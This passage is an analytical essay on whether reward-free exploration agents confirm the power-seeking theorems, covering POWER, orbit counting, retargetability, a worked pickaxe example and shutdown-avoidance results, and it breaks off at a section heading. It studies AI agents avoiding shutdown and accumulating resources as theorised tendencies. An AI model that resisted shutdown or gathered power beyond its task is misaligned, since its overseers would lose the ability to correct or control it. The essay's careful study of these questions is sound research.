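# Do agents that explore without reward confirm the power-seeking theorems?

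## Background: power-seeking theorems and agents that explore without reward

The power-seeking theorems are about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting a numerical reward. They concern ideal agents, which act perfectly for whatever reward they have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most possible rewards make it optimal for such an agent to stay alive and keep a range of options open.

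Researchers on the practical side of the same field train exploration agents without a task or score. Each agent learns only from a signal it generates itself, such as how badly it predicted what it saw next. Some of these agents learned to avoid death in Atari video games. Others gathered water, wood and simple tools in Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft. Researchers had not rewarded any of this behaviour, so it looks like evidence that the theorems apply to real learning systems. Whether it is depends on exactly what the theorems claim and what the agents were maximising.

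### Markov decision processes

The theorems describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions open to the agent in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still makes a difference.

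Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The example has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state the robot can search for cans, or stand still and wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also return to its base and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat during a search, which may happen when it is already low, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it.

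A reward function expresses this in numbers. In the textbook, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. These rewards depend on both the state and the action, whereas in the theorems reward depends on the state alone. One can reconcile the two by counting "has just picked up a can" as a separate state. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, for example "search when high, recharge when low".

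What the agent maximises is the total reward over time, and the discount rate, written γ, settles how much the later part of that total counts. If the rewards at successive steps are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the agent maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Close to 1, the distant future counts nearly as much as the present. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives another reading of the same number: it is as if there were a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the whole interaction ends, so that an agent with γ = 0.9 reckons on about ten more steps. An optimal policy is one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state, and a finite Markov decision process always has at least one.

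An optimal policy can maintain something that carries no reward, such as the robot's battery charge. The textbook leaves most of the quantities as symbols, so this example assumes that searching collects 2 cans and waiting collects 1, that searching on a high battery leaves it high 70% of the time, that searching on a low battery avoids running it flat 60% of the time, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table gives the expected discounted reward, starting from a low battery, for taking each of the three actions now and acting optimally afterwards.

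| What happens when the battery runs flat | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue with a full battery, penalty of 3 | 13.3 | 13.8 | **14.2** |
| Rescue with a full battery, no penalty | **15.9** | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| No rescue, no penalty: the robot stays off for good | 8.9 | 13.8 | **14.2** |

The robot recharges when its designers penalize it for running out of battery. Without the penalty, it stops recharging, because a rescue returns it to the office with a full battery. If nobody rescues it, the robot recharges even without the penalty, because running out of battery would permanently end its can-collecting. A dead battery is then a terminal state, meaning one that the robot cannot leave.

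Whether the robot protects its battery depends on the discount rate and the reward function. At γ = 0, the robot that nobody rescues would still search on a low battery, because searching yields 1.2 cans on average at that step, compared with 1 for waiting and none for recharging. A robot rewarded for standing still would not need the charger, since waiting uses no power. So not every reward function makes an agent protect its battery, but one can ask how many do.

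### The instrumental convergence thesis

Charge is an instrumental goal for the robot, meaning that it is useful for achieving another goal. Capturing pieces is likewise an instrumental goal in chess, where the aim is to win. The textbook warns designers against rewarding captures, because a program might then find a way to take pieces but lose the game.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper about advanced AI, Bostrom (2012) argued that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. One of his candidates is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even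 if it places no value on survival itself. Another is resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power can serve nearly any project.

Bostrom qualifies this claim more than people who cite him tend to. He says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, and he mainly has superintelligent agents in mind. He also allows that an agent may do better not to gather resources if it lacks the technology to gather them easily or turn them into something useful. He gives no way of counting what makes up "a wide range".

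Turner and colleagues hold an environment fixed and vary the reward function by swapping which states carry which rewards. They prove that, if the environment has certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for at least as many of these variants as closing them off. They use the same kind of argument to show that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid terminal states such as death or shutdown. Turner and colleagues also define POWER, which measures how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

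The theorems assume nothing about intelligence or reasoning, and they would hold even for an optimal policy that was a lookup table computed by brute force. They do assume optimality, and Turner and colleagues caution that real systems rarely learn optimal policies. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies but do not prove it. The paper's claim that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when the discount rate is near 1 has even weaker support, since it is a conjecture based on extrapolation. An agent collecting wood in a video game would bear more directly on that conjecture than on anything the paper proves.

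A neural network playing an Atari game is therefore neither the far-sighted planner that Bostrom describes nor the perfect maximiser in the theorems.

### Agents that only explore

Most interest in exploration comes from a practical problem. In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning zero in almost every state, and an agent that must make hundreds of correct moves before its first point has nothing to learn from until then. One remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself when it reaches unfamiliar situations. This bonus keeps the agent exploring until it happens to reach the real reward.

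In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents without any reward from the environment. They did this partly because designing a good reward by hand for each new environment does not scale. They also cite earlier evidence that an agent first trained on intrinsic reward alone can learn a new task much faster afterwards, and developmental psychologists' view that babies pick up useful skills through play with no goal. Nobody had systematically studied how such agents behave, so the team ran them in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games.

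In outline, the agent receives the image on the screen and picks an action, and a second network predicts what will come next, usually as a compressed description of the next image. The program then compares the prediction with the outcome, and the size of the error becomes the agent's reward. The second network keeps learning, so frequently visited places become predictable and stop producing reward. To keep its reward up, the agent has to find situations that the network still predicts badly.

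Prediction error is one of several exploration objectives. Murphy divides the field into knowledge-based methods, which reward the agent for learning about its environment, and competence-based methods, which reward it for reaching new goals or mastering new skills. The competence-based family includes empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks something close to power by design, so its behaviour would be poor evidence that power-seeking emerges in agents that weren't designed for it.

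An agent that explores "without reward" gets no reward from the task, but it still maximises an intrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues placed one such agent in a maze with a television it could control, and found that an agent can collect this reward without making any progress when it is itself the source of randomness. A curious agent's reward for a scene also shrinks as the scene becomes familiar, whereas the reward function in an ordinary Markov decision process is part of the environment and does not change.

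Researchers usually evaluate an agent that has no task by its performance on a task it never trained on. In the Atari experiments, the measure was the game score, which played no part in training. Burda and colleagues call the score a proxy, since a game may award points for things that have little to do with exploring it.

Crafter, a game Danijar Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), offers a finer measure. It has 22 achievements, and the success rate for each is the share of training episodes in which the agent unlocks that achievement at least once. The overall score combines these rates through a geometric mean, so raising a hard achievement from 1 to 2 per cent counts for more than raising an easy one from 90 to 91. Hafner designed the measure partly with agents without task reward in mind. They may do something a few times and then move on, but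 they still get credit because the score rewards breadth.

Hafner's test gives no credit for quantity, though. Unlocking an achievement ten times in an episode counts the same as unlocking it once, so an agent that picks up one piece of wood gets the same success rate for wood as one that hoards it. That is reasonable because Hafner set out to test ability, but it makes the success rates hard to use as evidence about accumulating resources.

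### Where the two lines of work met

The link between exploration agents and the theorems goes back to one sentence in the related-work section of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate instrumental convergence, Turner and colleagues cite "Burda et al., 2019" and write that avoiding virtual death in Atari games is instrumental both for completing the game and for optimising curiosity.

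That label could fit two papers, because Burda was also first author of the paper that introduced random network distillation, another way of computing a novelty reward, at about the same time. The reference list shows that it refers to the large-scale study of curiosity. That study is the more useful of the two here because its agents trained without either game reward or an end-of-episode signal, which normally marks the point after which no further reward can follow.

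The study does report that the agents avoid dying. Its explanation is that dying is boring, because it returns the agent to the start of the game, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well. Turner and colleagues cite this before their first theorem as an everyday illustration of Bostrom's idea, and do not present it as a test of their results. The illustration names only two objectives that favour survival, finishing the game and satisfying curiosity, which is far from "most" objectives.

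Death also works differently in the two cases. Turner and colleagues apply their theorems to Pac-Man and treat "game over" as a terminal state, which the player can never leave. Burda and colleagues made death one more transition for their curious agents, after which the game restarted from the beginning. This resembles the version of the office robot example in which a rescuer always comes, where the can-collector had no reason to save its battery unless someone penalized it. The curious agents did have a reason to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the opening screen, which was dull.

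When an agent that explores without reward stays alive, it may be doing what the theorems predict, or its behaviour may only resemble the prediction for reasons specific to curiosity and to how games restart.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent that gathers wood and tools is acquiring resources in the sense that matters to Bostrom's thesis or is only showing skill. An agent that roams widely and tries everything will learn to chop trees, among many other things, so a high success rate for wood may reflect only that skill. Resource acquisition in Bostrom's sense means getting and keeping things that widen what the agent could do later, beyond what its present objective calls for.

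## Deriving a testable prediction from the theorems

An experiment can count against a theory only if the theory predicts in advance what should happen. For the power-seeking theorems, the relevant prediction is the share of possible reward functions for which staying alive, or picking up a tool, is optimal. Turner and colleagues prove that this share is at least half for certain kinds of choice. They prove nothing specifically about tools or other resources, but their results do give a figure for picking up a tool in a suitably constructed small example.

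### The formula for POWER

POWER belongs to a state s. It also depends on the discount rate γ and on a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects when it starts from s, including the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) removes that first reward, which the agent cannot control because it is already in s. The discount weights of the later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into a weighted average reward per step. Without this fraction, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

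POWER at a state s is the reward per step that an agent starting in s can expect if its reward function is drawn at random and it acts optimally. Suppose every state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In a terminal state the agent has no choices, so POWER is 1/2, the mean of one draw. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in whichever it prefers, it gets the larger of two draws, which is 2/3 on average. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case in which the agent can visit a second state but has to step back out of it each time. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because an option the agent can use only every other step adds less than one it can keep.

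A state's POWER depends heavily on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. So a general claim that living gives more power than shutdown needs a way of comparing states that doesn't depend on a hand-picked distribution.

### Orbits and "most"

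Turner and colleagues get around this by swapping rewards between states. A reward function's orbit is the set of all variants, or permutations, that these swaps can produce. With three states and rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members. Action A is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with action B, if every orbit has at least as many members for which only A is optimal as members for which only B is. They define orbits of distributions in the same way and use them to compare the POWER of two states.

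This sense of "most" is stronger than the ordinary one because it must hold in every orbit. Whatever numbers one starts from, at least as many permutations must favor the predicted side as the other. It is also weaker, because an even split is enough and ties are not counted. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same number is the only member of its orbit, and it counts for neither side. The comparisons also hold only between pairs. Most distributions may give shutdown less POWER than one room, and most may give that room less POWER than another, without most of them agreeing on the whole ranking.

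The count gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and designers do try to write good reward functions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, supports equal weights by arguing that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to favour one outcome over another, and should therefore treat any assignment of values to outcomes as exactly as likely as its permutations. This may not tell us much about a particular agent, since, as Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, an agent maximises its own values and not permutations of them.

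If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, permuting the states leaves the reward distribution unchanged. Its orbit therefore has only one member, and a claim about "most" distributions in the orbit becomes a comparison of two probabilities. The pickaxe example below relies on this.

### Three results about what is optimal

Proposition 6.9 concerns an agent that chooses between two actions, and it holds at every discount rate. Its main condition is that the futures open after the first action contain a copy of those open after the second. A "future" here is a list of how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every list in the smaller set into a list in the larger. In the paper's example, the agent enters one of two rooms and cannot leave. It can settle in either of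 two states in the right-hand room but in only one of two in the left-hand room, so the right-hand room's futures include a copy of the left-hand room's, plus others.

If no third action leads into either region, going right is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as going left. If the agent cannot return to the starting point after going left, going right also tends to lead to at least as much POWER. To prove this, take any reward function that makes left strictly better and swap the rewards of the paired states. The result is a member of the same orbit that makes right strictly better, and the swap never turns two different functions into the same one.

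The copy has to match step for step, though, and Turner and colleagues concede that such symmetries are hard to satisfy. For example, if Pac-Man dies when he goes left, the game is over from the next step onwards and stays over. A copy of that future on the right would have to be a state that Pac-Man enters on the next step and never leaves, and no such state exists while ghosts are moving about the maze.

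Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by ignoring how long things take. It concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards from any finite stretch of time don't affect the average. The average depends instead on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution and I call a long-run outcome. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of a smaller set, and the other outcomes worth considering share no states with either. Then ending up in the larger set is optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as ending up in the smaller. In Pac-Man, the smaller set contains only the "game over" outcome on the left, and the larger contains the thousands of outcomes Pac-Man can still reach by turning the other way.

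Corollary 6.14 applies to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, ending up somewhere else is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as staying in that one. If it can reach a third, ending up elsewhere is optimal for strictly more members of some orbits. The corollary still allows the agent to pass through the state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room repeatedly without staying there. Death and shutdown are different because a terminal state has no exit, so an agent that enters it stays there. Turner and colleagues can therefore use a result about long-run outcomes to claim that optimal agents tend to avoid immediate death in Pac-Man, under reward functions that are mostly unlike the game's score.

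The word "immediate" matters because the "game over" state in their version of the game shows the final position, so dying now and dying later with more pellets eaten are different terminal states. Later deaths are among the outcomes that outnumber the immediate death on the left. A reward function that rewards only being caught in the far corner of the maze therefore counts in favour of survival at this junction, even though it leads Pac-Man to his death. The prediction is that an agent will rarely accept the first death available, which is a much weaker claim than that it will generally try to stay alive. The prediction also depends on the game not restarting after death.

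The theorem also makes no prediction when neither set contains a copy of the other. Tarsney finds the same limit in a more general setting, proving that no notion of power that would be favoured under all goals can rank every pair of options. The results for average reward strictly apply only at γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so at discount rates close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimal behaviour to future work.

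### From options to resources

None of these results is about resources such as wood, tools or money. The claim that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources remains a conjecture, and Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares published a different theorem in 2016 that deals with resources directly, but Tarsney points out that it makes substantial assumptions, namely that the world is divided into regions and that fixed rules determine how resources spent in one step produce new ones in the next.

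Knowing that resources give power and that the theorems are about power isn't enough to derive a prediction, because the optimal action doesn't always lead to the state with the most POWER. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives an example in Appendix B. From one state, an agent can go north or north-east. After going north it can end up in any of three final states, and after going north-east in only two of the same three. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, POWER is 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the north-east, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3. For two thirds of reward functions, the best final state is one of the two that both routes share, and the agent gets there sooner by going north-east.

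The theorems cover a resource only if getting it leads to a larger set of final outcomes than the agent could have reached without it, and only if the two sets don't overlap. In that case, one can count the outcomes in each set.

### The pickaxe at the fork

Suppose an agent in a survival game must make an irreversible choice among three options. It can die, which leads to one final outcome. It can go on without a pickaxe and settle in a meadow or on a beach, which gives two more. Or it can take the pickaxe and settle with it in the meadow, on the beach, or in one of three caves that it must dig to enter, which gives another five. Each of the eight outcomes has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises average reward, so only the final outcome counts.

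The largest of k uniform draws averages k/(k + 1), which gives the POWER of each branch. Each of the eight outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, which gives the probability that each branch is optimal.

| Branch | Final outcomes | POWER after entering it | Probability that it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Go on without the pickaxe | 2 | 2/3 | 2/8 |
| Take the pickaxe | 5 | 5/6 | 5/8 |

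The last column does not depend on the uniform distribution. There are 40,320 ways to assign eight different rewards to eight outcomes. Of these, 25,200 put the highest reward on an outcome reached after getting the pickaxe, 10,080 put it on surviving without a pickaxe, and 5,040 put it on death. The proportions are the same in every orbit where all eight rewards are different.

So for 3/8 of reward functions, taking the pickaxe is a mistake, and an agent that walks past it does not refute the theorems. The tendency to take the pickaxe exists only across the whole population of reward functions, so the calculation predicts a frequency. If we train a hundred agents to optimality on a hundred random reward functions, about 62 of them should take the pickaxe, give or take five. Each of those agents takes it because doing so leads to the one outcome the agent is heading for, not to keep its options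 open, since the optimal policy already reflects the agent's reward function.

The answer in the example depends on several conditions, the first of which concerns time. Suppose fetching the pickaxe takes k more steps than the other two branches, with no reward on the way, and the agent discounts. Everything beyond the pickaxe is then worth less by a factor of γᵏ, and the probability that taking it is optimal falls from 5/8 to 5/8 × γ³ᵏ. The exponent includes a 3 because the discounted reward must exceed three alternatives. At γ = 0.99, ten extra steps reduce the probability to 46 per cent, and fifty steps reduce it to 14 per cent. A far-sighted agent can therefore take the pickaxe in most cases where a moderately impatient one would not.

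It matters just as much that the agent can't undo its choice. If it can throw the pickaxe away later, taking it leaves seven outcomes open instead of five, and with average reward, taking it is never worse than going on without it. If the agent can also come back for the pickaxe at any time, both branches that keep it alive lead to the same seven outcomes, and there is no longer a prediction about this moment. This seems closer to the usual situation in a survival game, where a tree the agent passes will probably still be there later.

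### What the state records

The eight outcomes were distinct partly because "in the meadow" and "in the meadow with a pickaxe" counted as two. Suppose a modeller leaves inventory out and records only where the agent ends up. There are now six outcomes: death, the meadow, the beach and the three caves. The POWER figures stay at 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6, but the shares change:

| Best outcome | Inventory in the state | Inventory left out |
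|---|---|---|
| Only reachable with the pickaxe | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| Reachable with or without it | none | 1/3 |
| Only reachable without it | 1/4 | none |
| Death | 1/8 | 1/6 |

A third of reward functions are now indifferent to the pickaxe. (Strictly, a state without inventory no longer makes a Markov decision process, because whether the agent can get into a cave depends on something the state omits. The right-hand column is best read as a count over reward functions that ignore what the agent carries.)

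Suppose an agent can finish in the meadow with any number of pieces of wood from 0 to 9, without penalty. If the state records the number, each number is optimal for a tenth of reward functions. Nine tenths of reward functions therefore make it optimal to have at least one piece, but nine pieces are no more likely to be optimal than three, and the average optimal number is 4.5. Counting outcomes this way predicts that agents will have some wood, but it gives no reason to expect them to hoard it unless wood helps the agent get something else that the state also records.

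The dependence on how states are divided might suggest that one can get any answer by choosing a suitable division. Thorstad makes a related objection that if a large network of harmless states replaced the shutdown state, the same theorems would imply that most agents should go there and stay. *MDPs are not subjective*, a post on Turner's website, answers the worry about dividing states by arguing that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics together determine the model, so one can't declare a single state to be a million states that look alike. If that is right, an experimenter has to work out which states the agent's program can tell apart and fix the family of reward functions before predicting a frequency.

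### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are seldom optimal, so in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) set out to avoid assuming optimality. They consider any procedure that takes in parameters, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome, perhaps with some randomness. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation such that, whenever some parameters make A likelier than B, the permuted parameters make B likelier than A. Then in every orbit, at least as many parameter settings make B likelier as make A likelier.

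The main theorem quantifies this. Suppose there are n such permutations, the permuted parameter settings are all admissible, and different permutations never produce the same setting. Then each setting that leads to A has n partners of its own that lead to B, so at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In a version of Pac-Man with three final outcomes (death by ghost, an apple and a cherry) and rewards of 10, 5 and 0, two of the six permutations of the rewards make death the best outcome, and four make one of the fruits the best.

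This settled a question the earlier paper had left open by showing that more symmetries mean a stronger tendency. At the pickaxe fork, death has seven alternatives, so the theorem gives at least 7 to 1 against it, which is also the true ratio. For getting the pickaxe rather than going without, the theorem gives only at least 2 to 1, because the five outcomes with the pickaxe contain only two whole copies of the pair without it. The true ratio in this example is 5 to 2. Turner and Tadepalli state the general rule for fractional ratios only as a conjecture.

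The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise reward. An agent that minimises its reward still tends to keep Pac-Man alive, since there are more ways for the worst outcome to be a fruit than a ghost. The same is true of agents that settle for any outcome above a threshold, although ties are then common, and of an agent that picks a final outcome at random. That last agent differs from a random baseline, which picks each action at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that always heads for the ghost, whatever its parameters, because such a procedure is not retargetable.

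So the tendency requires little rationality, but changing the parameters must be able to change where the agent ends up. For an agent that learns, this depends on exploration.

#### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli derive a prediction for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player needs a key to get out of the first room. They imagine training agents with a reward that depends only on the items in the inventory at the end, with a set value for each key, sword, torch and amulet. The prediction is about whether the trained agent will leave the first room.

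DQN, a well-known learning algorithm for Atari games, cannot be retargeted out of the room. Published results show the basic version scoring zero, and Turner and Tadepalli infer from this that it never picks up even the first key. If it never holds an item, it never receives any of the rewards, so changing them makes no difference to what it learns.

If an algorithm can explore the three rooms to the right, its agent can stay in the first room and finish with nothing or with the key. By leaving, it can also finish with a sword, or with both the sword and the key. If all items have different positive rewards and the trained agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping those two rewards makes the agent leave to get the sword. This one permutation is enough to make the algorithm retargetable. The Go-Explore algorithm is probably even more retargetable, because it can find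 and return to a wide range of final inventories. Turner and Tadepalli argue this informally and ran no experiments with either algorithm.

They also calculate what a perfect maximiser would do. With positive rewards for items, leaving the room beats staying by at least 3 to 1. If every possible final screen can have its own reward, the ratio is enormous, roughly the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not. The two calculations use the same game and agent and differ only in the family of reward functions. People who design rewards usually choose something much closer to the first family.

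#### Exploration should strengthen the tendency

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that, in general, more impressive algorithms will be more retargetable and so show stronger tendencies. We can quantify this at the pickaxe fork. Suppose training makes an agent choose perfectly among the outcomes it has discovered, which are death, both outcomes without the pickaxe, and j of the five outcomes with it. It then takes the pickaxe with probability j/(3 + j).

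| Pickaxe outcomes discovered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the pickaxe | 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 5/8 |

When exploration is poor, most agents leave the pickaxe alone, contrary to what the theorem for optimal agents would suggest. The share of agents that get it rises as exploration improves, then levels off at the figure for optimal agents once they have nothing left to discover. This prediction is better to test than a single frequency because it includes both a direction of change and an upper limit. An experimenter could test it by varying how well the training explores while keeping the game and the set of reward functions fixed.

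Here, an agent that has a task explores to find out which outcomes give it reward. The prediction does not cover agents whose only objective is to explore.

In one sense, exploring also gives an agent more power before it acquires any resources. In Appendix C of their paper, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, which averages over the best policies the agent knows of rather than the best that exist. Their example has five final states, two of which are almost impossible to find. With uniform rewards and average-reward optimality, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start, one that has found the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. POWER rises even though the environment and the agent's resources stay the same. Anyone who uses this version of POWER to detect resource acquisition will have to separate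 increases due to knowledge from increases due to resources.

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarizes the extension as the claim that the more power is at stake, the greater the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking. The pickaxe table adds the condition that the power must be discovered during training.

### Agents in situations they were not trained for

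A trained agent may also face choices that never came up in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented by a reward function drawn at random from all those under which its training behaviour was optimal. Rewards for states the agent never visited don't affect that behaviour, so permuting them in any way gives a reward function in the same set.

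They then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it cannot reach any state seen in training. Suppose there are n states that the agent could each revisit often enough for the discounted number of visits to exceed one. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals make it avoid shutdown, or 80 per cent when n is four. This result requires that rewards are not negative and that the shutdown state gives its reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model a terminal state keeps giving its reward for ever.

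Krakovna and Kramar list the remaining assumptions. The most awkward one for exploration agents is that the new situation must be cut off from everything in the training data. An agent that has explored widely leaves less of the environment unvisited, so the result could apply to fewer situations.

### The predictions

The table lists what follows from this work, for which agents and when. "Share" means a share of reward functions, or of other parameters, counting every permutation equally and excluding ties.

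| Prediction | For which agents | Under which conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often as the other | Optimal agents, any discount rate | Its futures contain a copy of the other action's, step for step; no third action leads into either region | Proved by Turner and colleagues |
| The agent ends up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes at least as often as in the smaller | Optimal for average reward | The larger set contains a copy of the smaller; other relevant outcomes share no states with them | Proved by Turner and colleagues |
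| The agent avoids a given terminal state, such as immediate death, by at least n to 1 | Optimal for average reward | It could stay for ever in any of n other states; death is final | Proved by Turner and Tadepalli |
| The agent chooses set B over set A by at least n to 1 | Any procedure with n suitable retargeting permutations | The permuted parameters are admissible and all different | Proved by Turner and Tadepalli |
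| 5/8 of agents take the pickaxe | Optimal for average reward | The fork above: separate outcomes, no way back, inventory in the state | Follows by counting |
| The tendency grows as training explores more | Agents trained on varied reward functions | The larger set of outcomes is hard to discover | Speculation by Turner and Tadepalli |
| At least n/(n + 1) of agents avoid shutdown in a new situation | Trained agents with a randomly drawn goal that fits their training | No training state within reach; n states worth returning to; no negative rewards | Proved by Krakovna and Kramar |
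| Agents accumulate resources | Optimal agents, discount rate near 1 | Not specified | Conjecture by Turner and colleagues |

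## Deciding what an experiment could confirm

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what tends to be optimal in environments with a certain structure. They have been proved, so no game result can confirm or refute them. If an agent walks into a lava pit, that shows at most that the game or the agent didn't meet a theorem's conditions, or that the agent's reward function was one of the exceptions.

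Experiments can test a further hypothesis, which I will call the practical hypothesis. It says that when people train agents on objectives they actually choose, most of those agents stay alive and gather resources even though nobody rewarded them for it. This could be false while every theorem is true. It has two parts:

- **Usefulness:** survival and resources help with most of the objectives people choose.
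- **Discovery:** trained agents, which are rarely optimal, find this out and act on it.

Thorstad similarly separates usefulness from pursuit in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with many goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So evidence that something is useful isn't by itself evidence that agents will pursue it.

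### The argument from exploration results

Someone who wanted to use exploration agents as evidence for the practical hypothesis, and not just as an illustration, would need an argument like this:

1. The agent had no task reward.
2. It stayed alive and gathered items.
3. Staying alive and gathering items are power-seeking acts.
4. Therefore, agents trained in practice tend to seek power.

Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't quite rule out the possibility that someone trained the agent to survive, as it is meant to. An exploration objective may reward survival almost as directly as a game score would, since dying sends a curious Atari agent back to the opening screen, which offers little novelty. A defender can answer that this is what "instrumental" means, since survival helped the agent satisfy its curiosity without being part of the definition of curiosity. I think that's right, but it only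 shows that survival is instrumental for curiosity, and Bostrom's thesis is about goals that are instrumental for a wide range of objectives.

Premise 2 needs a comparison, because an agent that stands in a safe corner lives a long time and one that presses buttons at random will sometimes pick things up. "It stayed alive" is weak evidence until we know how long a random baseline survives in the same game. "Gathered" is also ambiguous, since it could mean touching an item once or keeping a supply of it.

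Premise 3 depends on what counts as power-seeking. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Applying this to an item means comparing the agent's POWER with and without it, and the difference can be tiny. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. Suppose an agent can pick up or drop a torch in one step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. Holding the torch then adds at most 0.01 to the agent's POWER, however many dark rooms it opens up, because an agent without the torch is only one step away from having it.

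The definition also leaves out why the agent acted. Thorstad points out that an agent can seek power in this sense because it wants to be in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. "Power-seeking" may therefore mean something innocent in premise 3 and something alarming in the conclusion.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it is about agents in general and the premises are about one kind of agent.

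### One objective is one case

The theorems concern shares of reward functions, but a single agent has only one objective. At the pickaxe fork described earlier, taking the pickaxe is optimal for 5/8 of reward functions. Suppose we want to know whether 5/8 of trained agents take the pickaxe or only half do. We draw one reward function at random and train one agent on it.

If the agent takes the pickaxe, that result is 5/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1.25 times as likely if the tendency exists as if it doesn't. If the agent walks past, the ratio is 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 0.75. Either result alone is weak evidence. If the tendency exists, an experiment would need about 95 agents, each with its own randomly drawn reward function, for the evidence to typically favour it by 20 to 1.

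A single case can be stronger evidence when the predicted tendency is very strong, but mainly against the prediction. If 999 in 1,000 reward functions favoured survival, one surviving agent would be only about twice as likely as under an even split, while one agent that killed itself would be 500 times less likely.

These figures assume that objectives are drawn at random, but researchers design exploration objectives to make agents roam widely. If a novelty bonus made agents die immediately, its designer would probably change it. So a surviving exploration agent isn't a fair sample of what most objectives lead to. An exploration agent that sought death wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, because "most" allows exceptions and anyone can write a reward function that rewards dying.

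Repeating the experiment with new random seeds doesn't fix this. We learn how reliably one objective leads to survival, but almost nothing about other objectives. Trying several exploration objectives helps a little more, but they are similar. Many of them reward the agent for encountering anything unfamiliar, so if survival helps with one, it will probably help with the others. A real test of the usefulness part needs experiments that vary the reward function so that the objectives reward different things.

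One case can be stronger evidence for the discovery part. A single clear example would refute the claim that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning never learn to protect themselves unless someone rewards survival directly. Exploration agents could provide that example if their survival is real and they learned it because it served their objective.

### Rival explanations and the likelihood ratio

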